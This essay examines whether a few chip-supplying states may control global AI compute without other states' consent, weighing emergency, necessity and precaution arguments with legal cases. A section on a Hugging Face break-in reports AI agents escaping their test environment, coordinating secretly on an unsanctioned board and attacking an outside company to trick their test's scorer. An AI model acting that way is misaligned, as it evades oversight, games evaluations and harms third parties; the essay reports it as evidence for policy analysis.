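# Emergency Arguments for Control of AI Compute by a Few States Without the Consent of Others

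## Who controls AI chips, and the argument for ruling them without consent

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. A few governments can regulate most of the world's supply, because the firms that design the chips, manufacture them and build the manufacturing machines are based in a few jurisdictions. According to emergency arguments for control of AI compute, the danger of an AI catastrophe entitles those governments to use this power over everyone without first getting other states' agreement. Such a catastrophe might involve someone using an AI model to design a new pathogen, or operators losing control of an AI system.

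Emergency arguments come in three forms. Necessity is the claim that a state broke an obligation because nothing else could avert a grave and imminent peril. Supreme emergency is the political philosopher Michael Walzer's term for a threat so grave and close that a community may override rights it must otherwise respect. The precautionary principle permits or requires action against serious harm before anyone has established how probable the harm is. All three arguments depend on a few states being able to control AI compute.

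### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who obtains a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and pass it on, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that sellers can therefore withhold them, and inspectors can count them and measure their performance. The data centres that train large models are hard to hide because they hold thousands of chips and use a great deal of power. Few firms can make these chips.

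Three American companies design most AI chips. According to January 2026 estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

These companies send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for outside customers. The most important foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Lahiri (2026), in *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*, cites an estimate by the market analysts Counterpoint Research that TSMC had 75% of the foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung of South Korea had about 6.4% and SMIC of China about 5%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports a similar estimate by the firm TrendForce. Both estimates include old and simple chips, so they probably understate TSMC's share of advanced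 chips, which Sastry and colleagues put at about 90% in 2020.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that, as of early 2024, was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuit patterns. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no government could quickly build its own. Some analysts think other methods could produce high-end chips, but with a significant loss of efficiency.

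An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Three firms share the market for this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix of South Korea 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta rent capacity to others through the cloud, so customers use the chips over a network without possessing them. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute.

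Four governments therefore have most of the control over the supply of AI compute. The United States has chip design, cloud computing and some of the memory production, Taiwan has chip manufacture, the Netherlands has the lithography machines, and South Korea has most of the memory production. These are the main supplier states, whose laws reach the design, manufacture or sale of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. All others are affected states, whose access to AI compute depends on rules they did not make. India is a large example. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports that 90% of India's AI compute runs on American servers and that the more than 38,000 processors in its national AI programme are all foreign.

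China fits neither group neatly. Its companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. But China has its own chip industry. Over the past year, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused. In the same twelve months, the Chinese memory maker CXMT's share of the market for ordinary memory rose from 4% to 10%. Control over the chip supply may not last if it gives others a reason to develop their own.

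### Refusing to sell, attaching conditions, switching off

The mildest way for a supplier state to use its position is to refuse to sell, either by forbidding an export or by requiring a licence and declining to grant it. The buyer keeps the chips it already owns, but the effect is still large because the world's stock grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, if a state received no new chips for a year, its share of the total would fall to less than a third of its earlier level.

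A supplier state goes further when it exports a chip but sets conditions on how the owner uses it. The US rule of 16 November 2026 sets such conditions for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it can apply to chips already installed abroad, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. These conditions close a gap left by refusing to sell, since a company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in a third country.

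The most drastic use of control over chips is to cap their use or switch them off after they are sold. Sastry and colleagues discuss several designs as ideas to explore. Training the largest models takes thousands of chips working together, so a physical limit on chip-to-chip networking would cap the size of a training run without restricting smaller jobs. Remote enforcement would build a way to restrict the hardware from a distance into the hardware itself. Multiparty control would require more than one party to agree to a risky training run. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and the paper's contributors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable.

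Customers who rent chips can already be cut off, though, because the cloud company can end the service. Gupta calls this the kill switch. She thinks a "soft" version is more insidious, where the provider slows its responses or swaps its best model for an older one and can plausibly deny it. She is concerned about military AI, where a short delay can decide an engagement, but a hospital or tax office that runs on rented chips depends on its provider in the same way.

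### Consent and representation among states

A state consents to a rule when a body with the authority to bind it accepts the rule and the state could have refused without intolerable consequences. States usually consent by treaty. Representation requires only that a state have a vote, a seat or an agent in the body that decides, even if the decision goes against it. For example, a European Union member that is outvoted in the Council must apply a rule it opposed, but it joined the Union by treaty and took part in the vote. Control is unrepresentative when the states or people subject to it have neither consented nor been represented.

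The officials who license advanced chips answer to the US government and, through it, to US voters, not to the countries that need the licences. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the November rule requires five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) to have a US licence for advanced chips, with some exceptions, and the US Commerce Secretary may add others after consulting a cabinet colleague or the national security adviser. Their governments, like any company, have sixty days to comment on the rule, but it is already in force.

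One reply from defenders of such regimes is that buyers accept the terms of sale and some governments do sign up. In February 2026, for example, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that coordinates policy from minerals to AI deployment. Gupta regards that signature as managed dependency on terms set in Washington. How far it counts as consent depends on what India would have lost by refusing, which was probably a lot, since every option it had relied on foreign chips.

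Another reply is that a state's exports are its own business, since nobody has a right to buy from it. This is a good reply when the state merely refuses to sell, but it is weaker when the state has no competitor, because its refusal then determines what the other side can have at all. The reply gives much less support to conditions on use, which govern conduct on another state's territory, and almost none to switching off chips that the buyer has paid for.

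International bodies have not filled the gap. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Chesterman (2026) cites this estimate in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Chesterman objects to how often Maas writes about what "we" should do, because the word hides the difference between the states and companies that hold power over AI and everyone else.

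### A justified act and a right to rule

Legitimacy here means a right to rule, which is separate from whether any particular act is justified. A passenger who grabs the wheel when the bus driver faints does the right thing, but she does not gain authority over the bus. She cannot choose next week's route, and the other passengers do not have to obey her once the bus has stopped. Conversely, an elected government that passes a foolish law keeps its right to rule.

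International lawyers sometimes use the word "legitimate" differently. Some of them defended NATO's 1999 intervention over Kosovo as "illegal but legitimate", meaning that the act was right although the law did not allow it. But other states could claim the same justification, and Chesterman recalls that Russia cited those arguments for its annexation of Crimea and again for its invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

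The distinction matters for AI compute because a licence regime requires someone to keep deciding who gets chips, for what purpose and in what quantity. A supplier state can defend stopping a single shipment just by showing that stopping it was right, but to defend the regime, it must show why it, rather than some other body, should keep making these decisions.

A right to rule also includes a claim to obedience. If the supplier states have that right, an affected state that builds its own foundry or buys from a rival breaches a duty to obey them, whereas if they have only a justification, the affected state may be doing something dangerous but is not disobeying anyone.

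### The emergency argument in numbered premises

In its general form the argument runs as follows.

1. A catastrophe threatens.
2. Control of AI compute would avert it or make it much less likely.
3. The supplier states cannot obtain the affected states' consent in time.
4. No less intrusive means will do.
5. The world can trust the supplier states to use the control for that end.
6. Therefore the supplier states may impose the control without consent.

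The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, and treats them as independent, should put the probability that all five are true at about 33%. The actual figure would be somewhat higher because the premises are not quite independent, since a closer danger leaves less time for consent and fewer alternatives. Even so, a person can find every premise likely and still have reason to doubt the argument.

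Premise 1 requires a danger that is grave and that calls for action sooner than ordinary procedures allow, not just a possible harm. The section on what makes a danger an emergency covers whether AI risk meets these conditions, and the section on precaution covers how far someone can defend the argument without this premise when nobody knows how probable the harm is.

Sastry and colleagues themselves give reasons for caution about premise 2. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability out of less compute, so a limit that constrains developers today may not do so in a few years. Some narrow models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Controls also encourage evasion. Epoch AI cites an estimate that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, but doubts that smuggling could close the gap with the American cloud companies. The three test cases, including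 the US rule and a proposed US-China agreement, show how much control of compute can achieve.

Premise 3 is ambiguous. Consent may be out of reach because time is short or because the parties do not want to agree. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, mainly describes unwillingness. Washington has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept inspections that would open its models to outsiders. A supplier state that helped block an agreement is poorly placed to argue that none was possible. The paper also recommends drafting treaties in advance, with agreed red lines, for rapid use in a crisis. If states accepted these texts beforehand, much of the conflict between speed and consent would go away. Whether time is too short is part of the definition of an emergency,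 and the proposed US–China agreement is a test of what consent can be obtained.

The defenders' best evidence for premise 4 is that rules that apply only once a model is in use are weak. A copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, which makes it hard to find, and thieves can steal a model even if its developer never released it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must regulate development as well, and that compute is the most feasible input to track. That supports some control of compute but not the most drastic kind, because the measures they list include a registry of chips and mandatory reports of large training runs, both of which would intrude far less than a remote switch. The section on necessity examines whether control is the only way, and the section on limiting conditions covers proportionality.

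On premise 5, the present controls have aims other than averting a catastrophe. BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, presents the November rule as protecting American national security and commits to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology. A government might serve those aims and avert a catastrophe with the same licence, but nothing guarantees it, and where the two conflict, the licensing office works for the government. The sections on who decides that an emergency exists, the historical record of emergency powers, and conditions that could limit emergency control bear on whether to trust governments with this power.

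A critic could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion because they think the affected states have rights that no good outcome can override. The section on supreme emergency examines this objection. Another critic could accept that the premises justify a single act, such as halting a shipment or stopping a training run in time, but not a standing regime. A separate section discusses whether preventing a catastrophe can give anyone a right to rule.

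## What makes a danger an emergency, and whether AI risk is one

The first premise of the emergency argument requires a danger that is grave and too urgent for ordinary procedures. People also expect an emergency to end. Many dangers are grave without being emergencies, so someone could be very worried about AI and still think ordinary lawmaking and diplomacy are the right response.

### The parts of an emergency

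In *Emergencies and Politics*, the philosopher Tom Sorell defines emergencies as situations, often unforeseen, that carry a risk of great harm and in which someone must act quickly and decisively to avert or reduce it. An emergency is therefore both grave and urgent, and the definition also implies that action can still do some good. If a dam has burst and nobody can reach the village below in time, the situation is a disaster for the villagers but no longer an emergency for the rescuers.

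In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies*, the political theorist Nomi Lazar doubts that an emergency can be defined exactly. She compares recognising one to diagnosing a disease from a critical mass of symptoms. The main symptoms are urgency and scale. A threat is urgent when it is too pressing for the normal, years-long process of making policy and law. Its scale is the range of people it could affect, so a power failure that closes every hospital is an emergency for the government, while one man's heart attack is an emergency for him but not for the state. In ambiguous cases, Lazar wants institutions to lean towards caution.

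Lazar assigns an emergency to whichever level of government covers the people at risk. An AI catastrophe could affect everyone, but no government covers everyone. A supplier state that acted for the whole world might also rank its own citizens' safety above that of foreigners, which Sorell thinks a liberal government may do.

People also describe emergencies as exceptional. This can mean that events are out of the ordinary, though emergencies are not especially rare. Lazar cites a United Nations count of more than 90 countries that had a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 1995. "Exceptional" can also mean that the usual rules stop applying, a view Lazar traces to the German jurist Carl Schmitt. She rejects this view because it puts no limits on what politicians may do. She thinks that rights keep their force in an emergency and leaders remain accountable, although the need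 for order weighs more heavily than usual. Sorell similarly argues that the priority emergencies give to saving lives is already part of morality. If they are right, a supplier state that declares an AI emergency still has to show that something outweighs the claims of the affected states.

Finally, an emergency is expected to end. Lazar accepts that urgency can persist, as when a cancer patient needs urgent care for months. But she thinks time limits on emergency powers make sense because the longer a threat continues, the more time a legislature has to pass a considered law. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people living together are always close to war and so always need a ruler with unlimited power. Sorell replies that Hobbes treated too many disagreements as the beginnings of a war, and that people need such a ruler at most temporarily.

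Sorell adds that emergencies people negligently allowed to develop excuse less wrongdoing than unavoidable ones. Someone who negligently puts a life in danger, and then has to steal or lie to save it, has less excuse for doing so than a bystander would.

### Risks, crises and chronic dangers

A risk is any possibility of harm, near or distant, so every emergency involves a risk but most risks are not emergencies. A crisis is an event already under way that forces decisions, such as the 2008 financial crash or the COVID-19 pandemic, both of which Chatham House uses to study AI crises. A crisis, such as the collapse of a governing coalition, need not put lives at risk, and an emergency can exist before anything has visibly gone wrong. A chronic danger does harm at a roughly steady rate. Road traffic, for example, kills many people every year, and governments have time to debate the speed limits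 and vehicle standards they use to deal with it.

Governments can also make emergencies more routine, which Sorell calls domesticating them. His examples are fire drills and ambulance services. A fire is still an emergency for the people in the building, but the city doesn't need special powers to deal with it because ordinary law already provides a fire brigade. Chatham House similarly recommends that governments write contingency powers for AI in advance, to take effect automatically when pre-defined conditions arise. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and scrutiny. Whether a danger calls for action outside ordinary procedures therefore depends partly on which procedures a government has already created.

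### Two readings of urgency

A danger is urgent on the imminent-harm reading when the harm is about to occur, and on the last-chance reading when the last chance to prevent the harm is about to pass. Usually a danger is urgent on both readings or on neither. If a man falls into a river and will drown within minutes, a rescuer has only those minutes to throw him a rope. The two readings differ when prevention takes a long time or works only early on.

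Suppose a factory leaks a slow poison into a town's water. Nobody will fall ill for ten years, but anyone who drinks the water for more than a month will eventually die of it, and no treatment will help. On the imminent-harm reading, the town has no emergency until the tenth year, when nothing can be done. The last-chance reading gives the sensible answer, that the mayor should shut off the water today without waiting for the council to meet.

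Suppose instead that each year of drinking the water slightly raises everyone's chance of illness. Over decades this might kill more people, but there is no moment after which it is too late to act. If the council takes three months to pass a proper rule, people face three more months of slightly higher risk. This is a chronic danger, and a mayor who bypassed the council would have a much weaker excuse.

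Suppose astronomers are certain that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 15 years, and that a mission to deflect it would take 12 years to build and fly. States then have three years to agree on the mission. Ordinary diplomacy is enough if they can agree in two years, but if agreement would take five, the danger is already an emergency, even though the impact is 15 years away.

Let H be the time until the harm, L the lead time prevention needs, and P the time ordinary procedures take. Then H − L is the time left to decide.

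- If H − L is greater than P, ordinary procedures are fast enough.
- If H − L is positive but smaller than P, the danger is an emergency.
- If H − L is negative, it is too late to prevent the harm, and people can only prepare for it.

The imminent-harm reading considers only H, which is why it goes wrong on both the poison and the asteroid. (International law has its own test of imminent peril, which the section on necessity covers.)

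The last-chance reading is better but easier to abuse, because a last chance cannot be observed the way an approaching flood can. Identifying one requires judging what would work and how long it would take. For an asteroid, astronomers can calculate H and engineers can estimate L, but nobody has figures of comparable quality for an AI catastrophe.

The definition of P has a problem too. If the parties will never agree to a treaty, P is infinite, and any preventable danger counts as an emergency, however distant it is. This matters for AI because Chatham House thinks that binding global agreements to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are decades away at best. The sensible fix is to define P as the time that parties negotiating in good faith would need, so that no government can create an emergency by refusing to negotiate.

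Urgency can also come from the fear of losing an opportunity. In *Emergencies in Public Law*, the legal scholar Karin Loevy discusses two wartime leaders who felt great urgency because they feared the war would end before they had entrenched policies meant to outlast it. A state that supplies chips could be in a similar position. Its power over chips will shrink as China's chip industry grows, so it has a reason to act soon whether or not a catastrophe is close. The prospect of losing that power makes the danger itself more urgent only if using it would avert the catastrophe and nothing available later would.

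### How grave the danger is, and by whose definition

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) report that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, although experts generally agree that it is above zero. Most experts who give warnings do not claim that the probability is high, only that it is unclear and so cannot be dismissed. Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is old for this field, and "could" may cover very small probabilities. But a catastrophe on that scale would clearly be severe enough to meet anyone's threshold.

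The severity of a danger does not show how urgent it is, and neither do most of the well-known estimates, because they cover very long periods. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 0.18% a year. If all of it fell within the next five years, it would be about 3.6% a year. The estimate is compatible with both, but only the second would suggest that states have no time to negotiate.

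Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, criticise what these estimates measure. They argue that the field that studies existential risk has built the values of a small group into its central term. They discuss the usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an existential risk threatens either the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. Bostrom counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as such a loss. A world in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years, but without much new technology, would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, which most people would probably find strange.

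Cremer and Kemp call the outlook behind this definition the techno-utopian approach. It combines the hope that humans will give rise to more capable successors, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, and the view that effects on the distant future should often dominate our choices. They argue that few people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second. The field is also concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and it depends heavily on very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unrepresentative view may still be true, but they argue that it is risky to let such a small group determine which dangers everyone must take seriously and which risks are worth taking.

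How the harm is defined affects how much a government can justify with an emergency argument. Cremer and Kemp discuss a calculation of Bostrom's that starts from a 1% chance of 10<sup>54</sup> future people. The expected number of people is then 10<sup>52</sup>, so lowering the probability of catastrophe by one part in 10<sup>20</sup> is worth 10<sup>32</sup> lives, far more than the number of people alive today. On those figures, almost any measure would be worth the burden on the people who have to live under it. Urgency would hardly matter either, because the stakes would always outweigh everything else.

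Defenders of compute control can reply that the emergency argument doesn't need to include lost potential, because they can define the catastrophe as the deaths of a very large number of people now living. Cremer and Kemp grant that most people would agree that we should avoid extinction, and that disagreement begins when we ask which futures are worth protecting. I think the reply succeeds, but anyone who adopts this narrower definition can't keep using Ord's estimate of one in six. Journalists often report that figure as the chance of extinction, but it also includes outcomes such as an unrecovered collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia.

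Cremer and Kemp also doubt the estimates for AI. They argue that the field ranks AI above better-documented dangers such as climate change partly because nobody can yet rule out the stories about how AI might kill everyone. They question whether a survey of machine-learning researchers, which Ord's estimate for AI relies on, can show that AI is an existential risk. They wrote before the events of 2026, which have replaced some of the speculation with evidence, though not evidence of a catastrophe.

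Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments do once they accept that there is a threat of extinction. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to reassert their authority and hide how they use it. They cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters in countries that gave the executive more emergency powers, after adjusting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and weak institutions might explain both. Their nuclear example is closer to AI. The threat of sudden war led the United States to let the president alone launch its nuclear weapons, and they argue that this and the secrecy around it made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer.

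They do not oppose restraint, however. They criticise the field for dismissing bans and moratoriums as infeasible, and they point to the 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which seems to have curtailed research on weather as a weapon. The convention is a treaty between states, so it is an example of restraint with consent.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best recent evidence that AI systems can cause harm faster than institutions react is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

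Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how one agent set up the message board on 8 July after deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. Later, one agent found a way to get data out of Hugging Face, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. No legislature or licensing office works that fast, so anything that could stop such an attack would have to be in place beforehand.

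According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Rules that apply only after a company releases a model would not have covered it.

It was still far from a catastrophe. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Cheating on a test is a much less alarming aim than gaining power or causing harm. But the agents attacked an outside company to do it, which suggests that a system doesn't need a sinister goal to do something dangerous.

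OpenAI also limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the episode is good evidence of what the agents did but leaves open whether ordinary care would have prevented it.

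For compute control, the most important fact may be that the agents belonged to OpenAI, an American company. The United States already has authority over OpenAI, and refusing chips to Indonesia or Brazil would not have helped. The incident supports emergency powers over a supplier state's own industry much more than power over affected states. If a supplier state knowingly lets its companies run such risks, then by Sorell's point about negligence it has less excuse for wronging other states to contain the result.

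A defender could answer that the next group of agents might run in a data centre abroad, under a government that can't or won't stop them. That possibility is the best reason for wanting supplier states to have some power beyond their borders. But it is a prediction about how the danger will spread, and we can't infer from the July incident how soon that might happen.

### When the danger lasts for decades

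Perhaps the most serious objection to calling AI risk an emergency is that it has no obvious end. Powerful AI systems will be dangerous for as long as they exist, and nobody expects people to forget how to build them. A danger that lasts for decades looks like something to regulate, as governments regulate nuclear materials or road traffic. If it counted as an emergency, emergency powers would last just as long, much like the permanent authority Hobbes defended.

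Duration alone doesn't settle whether a danger is an emergency. Loevy treats emergencies as long-term processes rather than isolated events, and Sorell describes climate change as an evolving emergency. Loevy examines how law structures the response to an emergency and the new institutions that can come out of it, and Sorell thinks states can respond within a liberal and democratic politics. Neither takes the length of an emergency as a reason to set ordinary government aside.

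A better reply is that a long-term danger can produce an emergency when there is only a short time left to prevent the harm. A forest may be dry for ten years, which calls for forestry rules, but a fire that starts there on a windy afternoon is an emergency. Similarly, testers might find that a newly trained model can help someone design a pathogen, and then learn that thieves have copied it. For a few days the copies might all be in one known data centre, but after that there would be too many to find. Even if the harm were a year away, the last chance to prevent it would pass that week, before any treaty process could finish.

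I find this reply convincing, but it supports only a single act, such as switching off a data centre until the window closes, not a standing licensing regime.

Defenders reply that nobody can install a remote switch in the middle of an emergency, so the tools have to exist beforehand. That is correct, but preparation happens during the long danger, when there is time to ask for consent. Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance, and these could settle who may use the switch and when. Its paper gives a precedent. A US-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases, was ready for years before governments were willing to act on it. When they were, in 2016, the draft gave them the basis for the Kigali Amendment, which they could then put into effect relatively quickly.

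Some people think the window is already open and will last for several years, until companies build systems that nobody can control. This view would support a longer regime, but it is difficult to test. In March 2023 an open letter called for an immediate six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed, as Druzin and colleagues note. More than three years later, the letter's supporters could say that the window is still open, or that it has closed and we don't know it yet. Meanwhile, governments have had three years to pass laws and negotiate. Anyone who now claims a window of several years should at least be able to say what event would close it and why ordinary procedures could not finish before then.

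## Necessity: breaking an obligation to avert a grave peril

A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes escape responsibility by pleading necessity. The plea suits a supplier state because a state can plead it even against one that has done nothing wrong. A state may use self-defence only against an attacker, and countermeasures only against a state that has broken an obligation. Many lawyers distrust necessity because it has no such limit. In 1914 Germany relied on it to justify occupying Belgium and Luxembourg, and its chancellor told the Reichstag that necessity knows no law.

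### The five conditions of Article 25

The modern test comes from Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state may plead necessity only if it meets five conditions.

1. It was protecting an essential interest.
2. A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
3. Breaking the obligation was the only way to protect it.
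4. The breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
5. It had not itself contributed to the situation.

The state that pleads necessity has to make the case for it. In its commentary, the Commission adds that the state must show objectively that the peril exists, and that fearing it is not enough. The breach is not the "only way" if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one. A state's own contribution to the situation bars the plea only if it was substantial rather than incidental.

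One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. The ship was lost, and its oil was visibly threatening the English coast. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

A state cannot plead necessity to excuse breaking some obligations. These include certain rules of war and the peremptory norms, which no state may depart from, such as the bans on aggression and torture. The Commission also left the use of force between states to the rules that govern it, so a supplier state could not rely on Article 25 to bomb a data centre in another country.

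### Hungary and the Danube dams

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube to produce electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share, and later abandoned it, because it feared harm to Budapest's drinking water and to the plants and animals of the river plain. When the dispute reached the International Court of Justice, Hungary pleaded necessity.

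The Court rejected Hungary's plea in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Judgment)* (1997). It applied an earlier draft of Article 25 with nearly the same conditions, and held that these conditions were already customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The Court readily accepted that the natural environment was an essential interest of Hungary. But it found that Hungary had not shown a grave and imminent peril, had other ways to protect that interest, and had helped bring about the situation.

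Hungary had repeatedly said it was uncertain about the ecological effects and asked for new studies. The Court held that such uncertainty, however serious, could not show that a peril existed. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a trustworthy forecast would take at least five years of monitoring after construction. Both sides submitted extensive scientific evidence, but the Court did not need to decide whose was better, because Hungary had not shown a sufficiently certain danger in 1989.

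The Court said that Hungary had alternatives. It could have added gravel to the river to counter riverbed erosion, and purified river water for Budapest. Purification would have cost more, but the Court did not think that mattered. Negotiations were also under way that might have changed the project without ending it.

The Court also concluded that even if there had been a state of necessity, Hungary had helped, "by act or omission", to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. It asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in 1989, then stopped work three months later.

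The Court did accept that a peril far in the future can be imminent if, when the state acts, the evidence already shows that it is certain and inevitable.

### Argentina's crisis, judged twice

At the end of 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed. Unemployment reached almost 25%, nearly half the population lived in poverty, and dozens of people died in riots and looting. The government froze gas tariffs and stopped calculating them in dollars. American investors in gas companies then claimed compensation under a 1991 investment treaty between the United States and Argentina.

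Two of these claims went to separate tribunals at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for disputes between states and foreign investors. CMS, which owned a minority stake in a gas pipeline company, brought one of them. In May 2005 its tribunal rejected the necessity defence and awarded CMS US$133.2 million, according to *CMS v. Argentina* (2011), a case summary from IISD, a sustainable-development institute.

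In October 2006 the other tribunal reached the opposite result in an ICSID claim by the energy company LG&E. It held that Argentina was not liable for breaches between 1 December 2001 and 26 April 2003.

The tribunals disagreed partly about which test to use. The treaty had its own clause allowing measures necessary for public order or essential security. The ICSID tribunal in the CMS case asked whether Argentina met the conditions for necessity under customary law. The LG&E tribunal started from the treaty clause and held that a state can have several possible responses to a crisis and still be acting out of necessity. A committee that later reviewed the CMS award thought the tribunal had wrongly treated the treaty clause and the customary rule as one.

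But this doesn't explain the whole difference, because the LG&E tribunal also excused Argentina under general international law, as a later ICSID award in the same case confirms. The two panels therefore disagreed about the customary rule too. Reinisch (2006) asked in *Necessity in International Investment Arbitration* whether this split was necessary. The split shows that a supplier state would find it hard to predict the outcome of a necessity plea. Argentina's crisis had already happened and was documented in detailed statistics, so judges would probably disagree even more about a catastrophe that a state claims to have prevented.

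### Which obligation a supplier state would break

A state needs to plead necessity only if it has broken an obligation. General international law does not require states to trade with each other, so a supplier state that refuses to sell chips may break no obligation outside its trade and investment treaties. (Trade law has its own security exception, covered in the section on who decides that an emergency exists.) A government that only declines to license exports may therefore have no use for Article 25. The objections to a refusal are then mostly moral and political, though the absence of a legal breach does not make the government's control representative.

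Conditions on the use of chips abroad are harder to classify. If the only penalty is that the supplier sells no more chips, the condition works much like a refusal to sell. If the supplier's officials inspect a foreign data centre without the host government's permission, they violate that state's sovereignty.

A supplier state that remotely disabled chips after their sale abroad could violate the host state's sovereignty and the rule against intervening in its affairs. It could also breach any trade or investment agreement that protects the buyer. Governments disagree about how far sovereignty protects a state against remote interference that causes no physical damage, so the supplier state might deny that it had broken any rule. That denial would be difficult to defend if the shutdown disabled a hospital.

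Consent would make the plea unnecessary. Under Article 20 of the same Articles, a state can consent in advance to an act that would otherwise wrong it. The supplier cannot argue that the other state would have agreed if asked, and coercion can make consent invalid. A company also cannot consent on behalf of its government, so if an Indonesian company accepts terms of sale that include a remote switch, Indonesia has not agreed to let another state use it.

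### Whether the peril and the alternatives pass the test

A supplier state would have little trouble showing that an essential interest was at stake. The survival of its people qualifies, and the Commission accepts that a state may also act for an interest of the international community as a whole, so a government could say that it was protecting everyone. Russia did something similar in 1893, when it banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas to save a seal population from extermination.

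The peril requirement is harder to meet. The Court's test differs from both readings of urgency in the previous section because the harm can be distant but must be highly certain. The asteroid that will certainly hit the Earth in 15 years would meet the test, but a possible AI catastrophe in five years would not if experts can say only that its probability is unclear. In that respect, the case for controlling AI compute looks a lot like Hungary's case against the dams.

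Defenders can reply that a peril is itself a risk, as the Court acknowledged. The Commission also allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Suppose engineers measure the cracks in a dam and find a 10% chance that it will collapse this week. The village below will probably survive, but it is clearly in peril. By the same reasoning, a well-supported 10% chance of an AI catastrophe could be enough to establish a peril.

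This is a good reply, but it depends on the 10% being well supported. If testers have shown that a stolen model can help design a pathogen, their results are something like the engineers' measurements. They have no such results for AI in general, so here too the argument supports a single shutdown better than a standing licence regime.

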